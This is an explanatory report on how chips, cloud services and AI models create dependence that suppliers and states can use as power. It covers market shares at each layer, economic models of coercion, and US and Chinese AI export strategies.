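# Technology Stack Dependence as Power: Chips, Cloud and AI Models

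## The AI stack and who controls each layer

An AI service such as a chatbot depends on a long chain of other products. One firm builds the machines that print chips, another designs the chips, others manufacture them and fill data centres with them, and another trains the model. The *AI stack* is all of these layers together, from chipmaking equipment at the bottom to applications at the top.

A few firms in a few countries lead at each layer, so nearly everyone who uses AI relies on suppliers abroad. These suppliers may be able to raise prices, refuse service or monitor what passes through their systems. Governments have paid close attention to this since October 2022, when the United States placed broad export controls on advanced AI chips bound for China. Export controls require suppliers to get a government licence before providing listed goods, software or technology to foreigners.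 States that host the leading suppliers debate whether to spread their technology or withhold it, while other states debate whether to build their own stack or use several suppliers and bargain with them.

To *depend* on a supplier is to rely on it for something one could not replace in time to avoid serious harm. *Lock-in* occurs when switching costs, the one-time expenses and losses of moving to another supplier, keep a customer with a supplier it would otherwise leave. A *chokepoint* is a supply point with few substitutes, whose controller can deny others access. Lock-in can exist without a chokepoint. For example, a hospital may stay with a cloud company that has several good rivals because moving years of records and software would cost too much. At a chokepoint, a customer may be ready to switch but have no other supplier available.

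### Making the chip

The lowest layer consists of lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by a research group that tracks AI hardware, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines. ASML in turn depends on Germany and the United States, because it buys its mirrors from the German firm Zeiss and develops its light source in San Diego.

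The next layer is chip design software. Nobody can lay out billions of transistors by hand, so engineers use it to turn a description of what a chip should do into a layout that a factory can print, and to catch errors before anyone pays for manufacture. Two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence, lead the field, followed by Siemens EDA, the American arm of a German group.

Most companies that design AI chips own no factories. They send their designs to a foundry, a firm that manufactures chips for others, which is nearly always the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). In the second quarter of 2026, TSMC took 72.5% of the world's foundry revenue, while South Korea's Samsung took 5.9% and China's SMIC 5.4%, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Those figures include cheap, older chips for televisions and household electronics.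 For the most advanced processes, which AI chips need, Epoch AI puts TSMC's share at about 90%. Intel and Samsung both brought chips made on the newest, 2-nanometre process to market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). But those were a laptop processor and a phone processor, so the launches are weak evidence about who could make AI chips in bulk.

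An AI chip also needs memory that can supply it with data fast enough. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor, is the most expensive part of the finished product. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives South Korea's SK Hynix 50% of the HBM market in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and the American firm Micron 18%, after rounding. The Chinese firm CXMT's share of the wider memory market rose from 4% to 10% in a year, but it is not listed among the HBM suppliers.

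TSMC also does the final assembly. According to Epoch AI, it has essentially all the capacity for CoWoS, the packaging step that joins memory to processor. The shortage in 2025 was in packaging and memory, which get less public attention than lithography. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that year, but only about 12% of its advanced processor output. They could have got more processors by outbidding phone makers, but there was little spare memory or packaging to turn them into AI chips.

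### The chip and its software

*AI accelerators* are processors designed for the large numbers of parallel calculations that AI requires. Developers use them to train models and then for *inference*, which means running a trained model to answer requests. The processing power used for either job is called *compute*.

Nvidia, an American company, designed about half of the roughly 20 million accelerators that the five largest designers had shipped by late 2025, and over 66% of the computing capacity in use, according to Epoch AI. *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, puts Nvidia's share of the accelerator market higher, at over 80%. The difference is probably due to Google and Amazon, which design accelerators mainly for their own data centres. The computing power of the TPUs (Google's accelerators) shipped by its partner Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters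 of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Huawei, the main Chinese designer, accounted for about 6% of chips in 2025, but Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates the computing power it produced in 2026 at under 4% of Nvidia's.

An accelerator can't run a model without software that translates the model's mathematics into instructions for that particular chip. Nvidia's version is CUDA, which runs on Nvidia's hardware and which programmers have been learning and building on for two decades. AMD, Google and Huawei each maintain an equivalent for their own chips. This software layer is one reason customers stay with Nvidia, even though it requires no factory or rare material.

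### Data centres, models and applications

Data centres house accelerators by the thousand, and most users rent time on them through the cloud, meaning over a network from a company that owns the machines. The largest of these companies are called *hyperscalers*. Epoch AI calculates that five American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Most developers of leading models do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

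The location of AI compute is a separate question from its ownership. In April 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, launched an index of government-backed AI projects. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* places 90% of the compute for developing and running frontier AI in the United States and China. That figure comes from Epoch AI's June 2025 analysis of large computing clusters, in which Germany, Japan and France, all traditional leaders in supercomputing, had become marginal. A newer Epoch AI count, published in October 2026 and based on customs records, gives the United States 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 and China about 10%. The two counts measure different things, but the newer one suggests a combined share closer to 80% than 90%. China's share is less certain, because Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute would amount to roughly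 a third of all the compute in the country. MUFG puts the European Union's share below 5%.

The number of data centres in a country is a poor measure of its computing capacity. The United States hosts 5,427, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to the Stanford AI Index as MeriTalk reported it in April 2026. But data centres vary widely in capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest.

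A *foundation model* is a large general-purpose AI model that serves as the base for many applications, and a *frontier model* is one of the most capable at a given time. CNAS finds that American and Chinese companies have developed virtually all of the top-ranked models. The main American developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the main Chinese developers include Moonshot and Alibaba. France has Mistral. Many Chinese models are *open-weight*, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters and run the model on their own machines.

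The gap between American and Chinese AI depends a good deal on the measure. In March 2026, the best American model led the best Chinese one by just 2.7% on Stanford's index. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a July test in which British and American government evaluators gave Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 41 recent software flaws to turn into working attacks. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target, while the strongest closed models reached it for an average of twenty flaws. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI.

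Applications are the products people use directly, such as coding tools or software that drafts a doctor's letters. A small firm can enter this layer by renting a model and adding only what its customers need, so leadership is spread more widely here than in any lower layer. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) ranks the European Union and the United Kingdom as leaders in applications alongside the United States and China.

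### One request from a hospital

Suppose a doctor in Leipzig asks the hospital's AI assistant to summarise a patient's notes. The assistant, made by a German software firm, sends the notes to Claude, Anthropic's model, on Amazon's cloud servers in Frankfurt. Nvidia's software divides the calculation among Nvidia accelerators, which contain memory from SK Hynix and processors that TSMC made with ASML's machines. Engineers laid out the design of those processors in Synopsys's software. Although this example is hypothetical, each of these dependencies is common.

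| Layer | Firm | What it could do, and how soon the hospital would notice | Who could lawfully order it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | German software firm | Suspend the account: at once | Germany, under EU data-protection and medical-device law |
| Foundation model | Anthropic | Disable the model: at once | United States, through export controls |
| Data centre and cloud | Amazon | Close the account: at once | United States, through sanctions; Germany, for a site on its soil |
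| Chip software | Nvidia | Withhold updates and support: months | United States |
| Accelerator | Nvidia | Refuse new chips: a year or more | United States |
| Memory | SK Hynix | Stop supplying Nvidia: a year or more | South Korea; United States for some products |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Stop making Nvidia's chips: a year or more | Taiwan; United States for some products |
| Chip design software | Synopsys | Withdraw licences, which delays future chips: years | United States |
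| Lithography | ASML | Stop selling and servicing machines: years | Netherlands; United States for some products |

The delays are rough estimates, but their order is fairly certain. Anthropic or Amazon could end the service in minutes. If ASML shut down tomorrow, the doctor would still get a summary because the chips in Frankfurt already exist. Problems would come later, as those chips wore out or became outdated.

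The situation in the second row has already occurred. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones, so it disabled both models for everyone, and businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning, as Woodward and Rogoyski describe. A hospital using one of Anthropic's older models would presumably have been unaffected.

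German authorities can also stop the service, at the top layer in the table, but they cannot make a foreign company continue it when the company's own government has forbidden it.

### No country holds every layer

The United States appears in every row of the table except the first, partly because its export rules cover some foreign goods that contain or rely on American technology. But being able to block a product's sale doesn't mean being able to make it. American firms design most of the world's accelerators and own most of its AI compute, but they still need Dutch lithography machines, Taiwanese factories and Korean HBM, which makes up more than four-fifths of the supply. CNAS concludes that no country, including the United States, can fully control the inputs to frontier AI.

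Tanner and colleagues score China as a leader in every layer of the stack. The United States falls short of that because they score it lower on physical inputs such as minerals and energy. But China is not self-sufficient. Chinese chipmakers cannot buy EUV machines, and Epoch AI estimates that without foreign memory, Huawei's compute output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028. The same group calculates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States.

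Who appears to lead also depends on how finely one divides the stack. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses only hardware, software and an interface layer where applications sit. With so few layers, the United States would seem to lead in all of them, and the Dutch and Korean firms it cannot do without would be hidden within "hardware". Tanner and colleagues count the European Union as a leader in everything except compute hardware, although the only maker of EUV machines is European. A finer division is more useful for judging dependence because a single missing input is enough to halt production.

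Independence at one layer does little to secure independence at the layer below. Epoch AI found that Google held more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025, thanks to its own TPUs. These chips free Google from relying on Nvidia, but it still relies on TSMC to make them. A consortium under SK Telecom trained South Korea's A.X K1, a 519-billion-parameter model, from scratch to reduce reliance on foreign models, but used Nvidia accelerators to do so. A country that builds a national data centre to avoid American cloud companies generally fills it with American chips. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) argues that, at the physical base of the stack, no layer can escape the limits of the one beneath it. The paper also distinguishes legal sovereignty (who owns a system and whose law governs it) from operational sovereignty (who can actually run it). For example, a hospital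 can legally own a server and its software but lack the electricity or spare parts to keep it running.

The Leipzig hospital could still reduce its dependence by downloading an open-weight model and running it on its own servers on site. It would then no longer rely on Anthropic or Amazon. It would still rely on Nvidia, SK Hynix, TSMC and ASML, but they can't shut down servers the hospital already has by refusing to sell it more. Losing a supplier would therefore take a year or more to affect the hospital, whereas now it can take minutes. In return, the hospital would have to run the servers itself and perhaps use a weaker model.

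## How dependence becomes power

Most work on this subject goes back to Albert Hirschman's 1945 book *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade*. Hirschman wanted to explain how Germany had used trade to put pressure on its smaller neighbours before the war. He reasoned that because both sides gain from trade, either can threaten to stop it. The threat is effective when stopping would hurt the partner far more than the country making the threat, because the partner gains a lot from the trade and cannot easily replace it.

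Adam Smith had expected free trade to remove this danger by spreading commerce across so many small channels that nobody would need to worry about losing one. Hirschman doubted this and devised an index to measure how concentrated a country's trade was. The modern version squares each supplier's share and adds the results, so ten equal suppliers score 0.1 and a single supplier scores 1. TSMC's 72.5% share of foundry revenue alone puts that market above 0.5. According to *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025), economists kept using the index, mainly to measure competition between firms, but largely forgot the theory behind it until recently.

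In *Power and Interdependence* (1977), Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye distinguished *sensitivity* from *vulnerability*. Sensitivity is how quickly and how badly a disruption hurts before the injured side has changed its policies. Vulnerability is the harm that remains after it has adapted as well as it can. Two countries that import the same share of their oil are about equally sensitive to an embargo, but if only one can open its own wells at moderate cost, the other is much more vulnerable. The Leipzig hospital is sensitive to Anthropic's decisions because it could lose its AI assistant within minutes. Its vulnerability depends on how soon its software supplier could connect another model, and on whether the same government could switch that one off too.

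Vulnerability gives the more lasting power. Sensitivity can still matter in a crisis, when the side making the threat needs a concession within days.

### What a locked-in customer will pay

Economists have studied a similar problem between firms and their customers. *Coordination and Lock-In* (2007), by Joseph Farrell and Paul Klemperer, reviews the research on switching costs and network effects. Switching costs come from a customer's own past choices, such as training staff or writing software around one product. Network effects make some products more useful as more people use them, which ties each customer to what others choose. Nvidia's CUDA software has both. A programmer who leaves it must learn a new system, and a company that leaves it also gives up a large supply of ready-made code and of people who already know CUDA.

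Suppose a ministry pays a cloud company 10 million euros a year. A rival would charge 11 million a year, and moving would cost 15 million once. Over five years, leaving would cost 15 million plus five payments of 11 million, or 70 million in all. Staying costs the same 70 million if the current supplier charges 14 million a year, so the supplier can raise its price to that level before the ministry gains by leaving. In general:

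highest price = rival's price + (moving cost ÷ years considered)

The supplier can therefore charge up to 4 million a year more than it does now, 1 million because the rival's price is higher and 3 million because of the moving cost. At an interest rate of 5%, the ceiling would be about 14.5 million a year, because the ministry would pay for the move at the start and get the savings later. The number of years considered makes a bigger difference, and a minister who looks only two years ahead would accept up to 18.5 million a year.

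These sums can make lock-in look more profitable than it is. Suppliers know that a customer will find it hard to leave, so they compete to win it with low opening prices or free credits. Farrell and Klemperer describe this pattern as bargains followed by rip-offs. The ministry may have received part of the 20 million in advance through such offers, though a later minister will have to pay it back.

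### What a sudden cut-off costs

Suppose the supplier ends the service without notice, and the ministry needs 90 days to get a replacement running. Each day without the system costs the ministry 2 million in late payments, errors and work done by hand. Over the 90 days, the ministry loses 180 million, while the supplier loses about 2.5 million in fees, at 10 million a year.

The ministry's loss is nine times the most that the supplier could have gained by raising prices over five years. The harm from a cut-off depends on the damage done each day and the number of days before a replacement works, whereas lock-in depends on the cost of moving and on what rivals charge. A standby system that could take over in ten days would reduce the loss from 180 million to 20 million, but if it were too slow or expensive for the ministry to want in normal times, it would do little to hold down the price.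 An agreement capping the price for ten years would solve the pricing problem but leave the ministry just as exposed to a cut-off.

A firm acting for profit would rarely cut off a customer. It would lose 2.5 million in fees directly, and it would also frighten other customers. If five customers of the same size left for five years, the firm would forgo 250 million in revenue. A government that orders the cut-off bears little of that cost, and it may want something other than money. So lock-in mostly gives firms commercial power, while the power to coerce generally belongs to the states that can give those firms orders.

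### Hubs, chokepoints and panopticons

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain how states acquire this power. They study whole networks, whereas Hirschman had looked mainly at pairs of countries. They argue that networks tend to develop *hubs*, points through which much of the traffic passes. Newcomers connect where most others already are, which makes the hub more attractive to the next newcomer. One example is SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to arrange international payments. In 1977 it carried about 3,000 messages for some 500 firms, and by 2016 it carried more than 6.5 billion a year for about 11,000 institutions. Its founding banks wanted cheaper and safer messages and did not plan to create an instrument of foreign policy.

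A state with authority over a hub can block others from it or punish them for using it, which Farrell and Newman call the *chokepoint effect*. It can also collect the information that passes through the hub, which they call the *panopticon effect*, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people could watch everyone else. Both effects are old. Before the First World War, Britain dominated the world's undersea telegraph cables and planned to use them to disrupt its enemies' economies, and Germany responded by trying to develop wireless.

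A state can exploit the hubs on its soil only if it has legal or physical jurisdiction over them and domestic institutions able to use them, such as laws that permit the action and an agency with the power to carry it out. Farrell and Newman tested this on two networks. In finance, the United States and its allies could both watch payments and cut banks off. On the internet, Washington could compel American companies to hand over data, but it had no institutions for cutting other countries off. European privacy law made it harder for European governments to exploit the data that passed through their territory.

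In AI, the United States meets both conditions for cloud services and models. It has jurisdiction over most of the leading firms, and export controls give it the legal means to deny access, as in the Anthropic case. For lithography it needs Dutch help, as Farrell and Newman would expect where several states share control of the hubs.

Jurisdiction also changes what counts as an alternative. If the ministry moves from Amazon to Microsoft, it has a new supplier and perhaps a better price, but the same government can order both companies to stop serving it. A firm's hold on a customer can be judged by that firm's share, but judging a state's hold requires adding together the shares of all the suppliers under its jurisdiction.

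### How much power a given share confers

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger have modeled these ideas mathematically in several papers. They call the state that makes threats the *hegemon*, and define its power as its ability to get others to do what they would otherwise refuse. A target complies only if it would lose less by complying than by being punished. The difference is the most the hegemon can demand, whether in money, trade concessions or votes at the United Nations.

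In the simplest model of Clayton and colleagues, a country that loses access to the hegemon's goods suffers a loss of

β ÷ (σ − 1) × log(1 ÷ (1 − Ω))

Here Ω is the share of the country's spending that goes to goods the hegemon can withhold, and σ (the elasticity of substitution) measures how readily the country can use other goods instead. β measures how much output grows when a producer uses more of every input. The formula applies when σ is above 1. At 1 or below, losing any input stops production. A new data centre that cannot obtain accelerators is close to that case.

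Easier substitution reduces the loss. Raising σ from 2 to 5 cuts it by three quarters. Substitution is usually harder within a week than over several years, so an abrupt cut-off does much more harm than a planned move.

The effect of market share is less intuitive. For a single type of input, such as payment services, the same curve applies to the hegemon's share of that input, scaled down by the input's weight in total spending. With everything else held constant, the formula gives these results:

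| Share of the input the hegemon controls | Loss from a cut-off, relative to a 50% share |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 |
| 85% | 2.7 |
| 90% | 3.3 |
| 95% | 4.3 |
| 99% | 6.6 |

Raising control from 85% to 95% of a target's supply adds more power than raising it from 50% to 80%. Near full control, the target has only a few other suppliers to fall back on, so each one matters a great deal. In *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) apply this to trade data and find that American power rests heavily on financial services, where the United States and its allies often supply more than 80% or 90% of what a country uses. Almost all of China's power comes from manufacturing.

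The curve is encouraging for dependent countries because even a small alternative can greatly reduce the power held over them. In an earlier version of the paper, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2024) estimate that if rivals built an alternative financial system, most of the loss of American power would come as its share rose from 1% to 10%, and less from the next 40 percentage points. They also estimate that the American-led coalition's financial power over Russia had roughly halved by 2021, after Russia shifted away from Western finance following the 2014 sanctions. These figures depend on the assumed value of σ, which is hard to measure. An alternative also helps only if it can do the work required, so a hospital gains nothing from an AI chip with 10% of the market if the chip cannot run the hospital's software.

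### Why joint threats are stronger

A hegemon can also combine threats. Suppose two American cloud companies each have 40% of a country's cloud spending. If one withdraws, customers can move much of their work to the other. If both withdraw, the formula gives a loss more than three times as large as if only one does.

*A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) identifies another advantage, which arises where courts cannot enforce contracts. Suppose a foreign buyer could gain 6 million by taking delivery of equipment and refusing to pay. Losing the supplier would cost the buyer only 5 million in future business, so the supplier expects to be cheated and refuses to sell. The hegemon then announces that a buyer who cheats the supplier will also lose its cloud service, worth another 4 million. Cheating would now cost the buyer 9 million, so the supplier can trust it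 and the sale goes ahead.

In this example the threat benefits the buyer, which can now get the equipment and may therefore agree to the hegemon's other demands. China's Belt and Road lending works partly in this way, according to Clayton and colleagues. It ties loans to trade and manufacturing, so a government that defaults on one stands to lose the others. This makes it safer to lend more, and China can ask for political concessions in return. The same logic suggests that a country that buys chips, cloud services and models from the United States is more exposed than it would seem from each purchase alone, especially if it also relies on American banks.

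### Why using power drives others away

Countries can anticipate threats and prepare for them. In the 2026 model of Clayton and colleagues, each country can use either a global payment system run by the hegemon or a weaker one of its own. Both work better when more people use them. The hegemon wants everyone on the global system, partly because it is efficient and partly because the national alternatives weaken when fewer people use them. Each government responds by subsidising its own system and restricting use of the global one. In the basic version of the model, they all leave the global system completely and end up poorer than if nobody had been able to coerce them.

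Each departure also makes the global system less useful to those who remain, which gives them more reason to leave. Clayton and colleagues call this a "fragmentation doom loop" in the 2024 version. A hegemon may therefore keep more of its power if it can credibly promise to limit coercion, for instance through an international organisation with binding rules, because other countries then have less reason to build alternatives.

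The complete break-up results from the model's simplicity. Real countries face large costs in building a payment system, and far larger ones in building an AI stack. The basic model also has only one country that can make threats. Farrell and Newman's *The Weaponized World Economy*, published in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025, drops that assumption. They argue that the United States used chokepoints against others for over two decades without facing the same treatment, and must now deal with powers that have chokepoints of their own. If each side can hurt the other, what matters is who would suffer more and who can hold out longer, which brings the question back to Hirschman.

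In *Beyond asymmetry*, Hirschman later wrote critical notes on his 1945 book, which, according to the paper's abstract, had treated lopsided trade as the foundation of power. He came to think that he had neglected an opposing force. The relationship matters more to the weaker country, so that country may work harder to escape it than the stronger one works to prevent the escape.

### Four uses of dependence

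Suppliers and their governments can use dependence to raise prices, deny access, watch their customers, or shape standards and habits.

The ordinary commercial use of dependence is to raise prices. A supplier can do this without a government or a hub, as long as leaving would cost its customers more than staying. But raising prices uses up some of the supplier's other leverage. A ministry that already pays 14 million a year would lose nothing by an orderly move away, so threatening a further increase would not win political favours from it, though threatening to cut it off suddenly still would.

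Cutting off supply is the most visible way to use dependence as power. The supplier never has to carry out the threat if the target gives in, but if the target refuses, the supplier must either cut it off and take the loss or lose credibility with everyone else it might threaten. Clayton and colleagues note that a state which makes many threats over time may accept the loss from a cut-off now so that others believe its later threats.

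Surveillance is less damaging to the supplier's state than denial, since the customer keeps paying and may never find out. It works only if data reaches a machine that the supplier or its government can read. A hospital that sends patients' notes to a hosted model is exposed, while one that runs a downloaded model on a closed network is largely protected. Surveillance also conflicts with denial, because a state that cuts a customer off loses its view of what that customer is doing.

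Influence over standards and habits is slower and needs no threat. Political scientists call it *structural power*, the ability to set the rules under which others make their choices. When programmers in another country learn CUDA, or its officials write their rules around the features of one company's model, the supplier gains an advantage without having to demand it. States sometimes intervene deliberately. According to Clayton and colleagues, the United States pressed European firms to stop buying telecoms equipment from Huawei partly because such equipment becomes more valuable as more countries adopt it. Each European withdrawal made Huawei's equipment less attractive in places where Washington had no leverage.

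### Objections to the theory

Keohane and Nye expected lopsided networks to even out as new hubs appeared. Farrell and Newman reply that large networks have mostly become more lopsided, because users gain by joining the biggest one. In AI, recent evidence favours Farrell and Newman at the cloud layer, where the five American hyperscalers' share of compute rose between early 2024 and the end of 2025. But their argument is about the short and medium term, and two years of data cannot show what will happen over several decades.

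*The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, Drezner's introduction to a 2021 collection of essays on the theory, warns that commentators apply the idea too widely and now describe almost anything as weaponized. Drezner points out that Russia got uneven results from using its gas pipelines as leverage, and that fears about China's control of medical supplies during the pandemic proved exaggerated. Farrell and Newman had already excluded ordinary commodities with many suppliers and no shared infrastructure. These limits matter for AI because some chokepoints in the stack are not network hubs in any strict sense. ASML has no rivals in EUV machines because they are extraordinarily hard to make, and a chipmaker gains little from other chipmakers using them. Hirschman's older theory explains that dependence well enough, while the network theory is better suited to CUDA, cloud platforms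 and payment systems.

Pelc (2023), in *Weaponized Plumbing*, a review of a later book by Farrell and Newman, finds it hard to separate this power from conventional power. SWIFT is in Belgium, so Washington could not subpoena it as it could an American firm. It secured lasting access to SWIFT's data partly through conventional diplomacy, by offering to share intelligence with European governments. However, Farrell and Newman's theory predicts this, since it says that states must cooperate when no single state controls the hub. Their internet case also shows that size alone is not enough, because the United States was just as large there and still could not cut countries off. Pelc's other point, that firms are not just tools of the state and can exploit governments' fears, is harder to answer. He cites Intel, whose chief executive warned Washington against relying on foreign supply chains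 while the company planned to revive a plant in China. Intel then stood to become the largest beneficiary of American chip subsidies.

Pelc also argues that this power shrinks as soon as a state uses it, yet he notes that the dollar remains the world's currency and that users have mostly stayed. The formal models suggest how both could be true. If an alternative takes a few percentage points of the market, the hub still looks dominant, but anyone it threatens can now switch. Market share alone would therefore be a poor guide to whether dependence on American chip or cloud companies is weakening.

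A threat also has to come with a believable promise that the punishment will end if the target complies. After SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks, Iran's exports fell by 75%, Pelc writes, and its government made concessions on its nuclear programme. The Obama administration then eased the sanctions, but European banks stayed out of Iran because they feared that the US would reimpose them, which it did under the next president. A country that expects to be punished whatever it does has little reason to comply and good reason to look for another supplier.

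## The case for spreading one's own technology abroad

A supplier's government gains leverage only over countries that have bought its technology. Many American officials and companies therefore argue that Washington should help sell the whole AI stack abroad before China takes the same markets.

### Why a supplier wants more users

One argument for selling abroad is that foreign sales help pay for the next generation of technology, since designing an accelerator or training a frontier model costs about the same however many customers use it. Suppose a chip costs 5 billion dollars to design. If its maker sells 500,000 at home, each one has to bring in 10,000 dollars to cover the design. Selling another 500,000 abroad would halve that amount. Losing a customer to Huawei would raise the American firm's cost per chip and lower Huawei's. The argument is weaker during a shortage like the one in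 2025, when a chip sold abroad was often one that an American company could not buy.

In *Making American AI Export Promotion Work*, Leicht adds that wide use gives suppliers feedback they can use to improve their products. Leicht concludes that the United States needs to export path dependence, meaning that a country's early choices of technology should make it hard to switch later.

CUDA's network effects make foreign programmers valuable too. Jensen Huang often made this point as Nvidia's chief executive, warning that if American controls shut Nvidia out of China, developers there would build on Huawei's chips instead. He resigned in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom* (2026). The figures in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026), testimony to a congressional committee, fit his warning. Nvidia had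 at least 90% of China's AI chip market before 2023, and by 2025 Chinese designers had nearly 41%. But Beijing had planned since 2014 to lead in every major part of the chip industry, so it would probably have backed Nvidia's rivals even without the controls.

Supporters also expect to gain influence over rules. The Washington Examiner opinion article *America has a plan to win the AI export race* argues that a country that builds its hospitals or power grid on American AI adopts American privacy and security standards by default, a choice it calls "nearly impossible to reverse" once the systems are in place. The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* is more direct about power, saying Washington can now "leverage its market dominance" to serve its economic and security interests.

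Officials use similar language. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for "secure, full-stack AI export packages" for allies, as MeriTalk reported. Executive Order 14320, which President Trump signed the same month, set out to "ensure that American AI technologies, standards, and governance models are adopted worldwide", as quoted by CyberScoop. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wants the United States to be "the indispensable engine of secure, cutting-edge AI", according to the International Trade Administration's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026). Buyers are vulnerable to a supplier they cannot do without.

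### The American AI Exports Program

The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up an export programme, which it launched on 21 October 2025, according to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program*. From April to June 2026, the department invited consortia of companies to propose packages for foreign buyers. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) requires every package to cover five layers. An American company must lead each consortium, and no member may come from a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China.

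| Layer | Examples | Main rule on suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware and infrastructure | Chips, servers, storage, cloud services | At least 51% US content by value, though exceptions are possible |
| Data | Data pipelines, labelling systems | No supplier from a country of concern |
| Models | Foundation models, specialised models | Owner at least 51% American, with an exception for some open-weight models |
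| Security | Protection for models and systems | No supplier from a country of concern |
| Applications | Software for health, finance or government | No supplier from a country of concern |

The hardware rule shows how hard it is to sell a purely American stack. US content means value from manufacturing in the United States, so a package built around Nvidia accelerators might not reach 51% US content if their processors come from Taiwan and their memory from South Korea. The department does not automatically reject a package that falls short.

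*U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026), a summary by the law firm Simpson Thacher, describes the programme as excluding Chinese companies and technologies. The department will not accept any model from a Chinese developer, even an open-weight one. No Chinese company can be a member, subcontractor or local partner of a consortium, but a consortium can apparently include Chinese hardware parts from further down the supply chain if it discloses them.

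Allied companies can join, but mostly in supporting roles. In exceptional cases the department will let a foreign "national champion" be the main supplier of hardware or models, but only for its home country. Mistral might supply the model for a package sold in France, for example, but a package sold in Brazil could use Mistral's model only if an American firm deployed and supported an open-weight version of it.

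Once the U.S. Department of Commerce designates a package, American diplomats offer it to foreign buyers as part of what the department's *AI Consortia* calls a "menu". The consortium behind the package also gets priority when it applies for export licences and when officials refer projects for federal finance. Designation does not guarantee a licence, a loan or a customer.

The US Commerce Department received 78 applications to its AI export program, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). Officials had expected a third as many, IANS reported in *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). David Fogel of the Commerce Department spoke of "a race America has to win", while officials warned that they had too few staff. The department had planned to decide within 60 days of finding an application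 complete, but it named the first 33 consortia on 16 November, more than four months after applications closed.

By then the department had renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program, with SI standing for "Super Intelligence". *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes one of the packages, in which Salesforce, a business software company, combines its own cloud system and models with other developers' models and sells AI agents that run on them. On 30 November the department was due to open a second route, through which companies can seek help with a single deal without offering all five layers. No sale through the programme appears to have become public by early December.

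### Pax Silica

The United States cannot export a full stack without foreign machines, memory and minerals. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a partnership on AI supply chains whose early signatories included Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Officials announced further initiatives in June 2026 (Combs, 2026, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*).

In August 2026 the State Department offered up to 50 million dollars for a system that certifies the origin of chips, minerals and other AI goods so they can clear customs faster, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). The system will start with a trial at Panama's ports. Certificates of origin could also help the partnership's members keep Chinese parts out. The sum is tiny beside the 650 billion dollars that, by Chan's count, four American hyperscalers planned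 to spend in 2026. The partnership's value will therefore depend mostly on what its members agree to do with their own industries.

### China's route

China has far less compute to sell, but its companies give away many of their best models. Chan attributes this partly to a shortage of money and chips. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, a fraction of what its American rivals spend in one. American export controls also limit the chips Chinese developers can buy. These developers have concentrated on models that are cheap to run, many of them open-weight.

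This has won them users quickly. According to Chan, Chinese models have passed American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and developers now base more new models on Chinese ones than on American ones. Airbnb, an American company, relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for its customer service agent.

Chinese open-weight models can spread without using China's chips, but they give Beijing little direct power because users can run them on their own servers. China's likely gains are users accustomed to its models, influence over standards, and future customers for its cloud services. Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent are expanding their AI services abroad, especially in emerging markets, and customers who rent from them are exposed in the same ways as Amazon's cloud customers.

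A shortage of chips limits Huawei's hardware exports. Chan expects Huawei to make 750,000 Ascend 950PR chips in 2026, and a design closer to CUDA should make it easier for Nvidia's customers to switch. But Chinese AI companies are themselves short of compute, so they will probably take most of those chips. Loans could help Huawei win foreign buyers once it has more to sell. Chinese state banks have often financed its telecoms networks abroad, although it is less clear how much they lend for AI projects.

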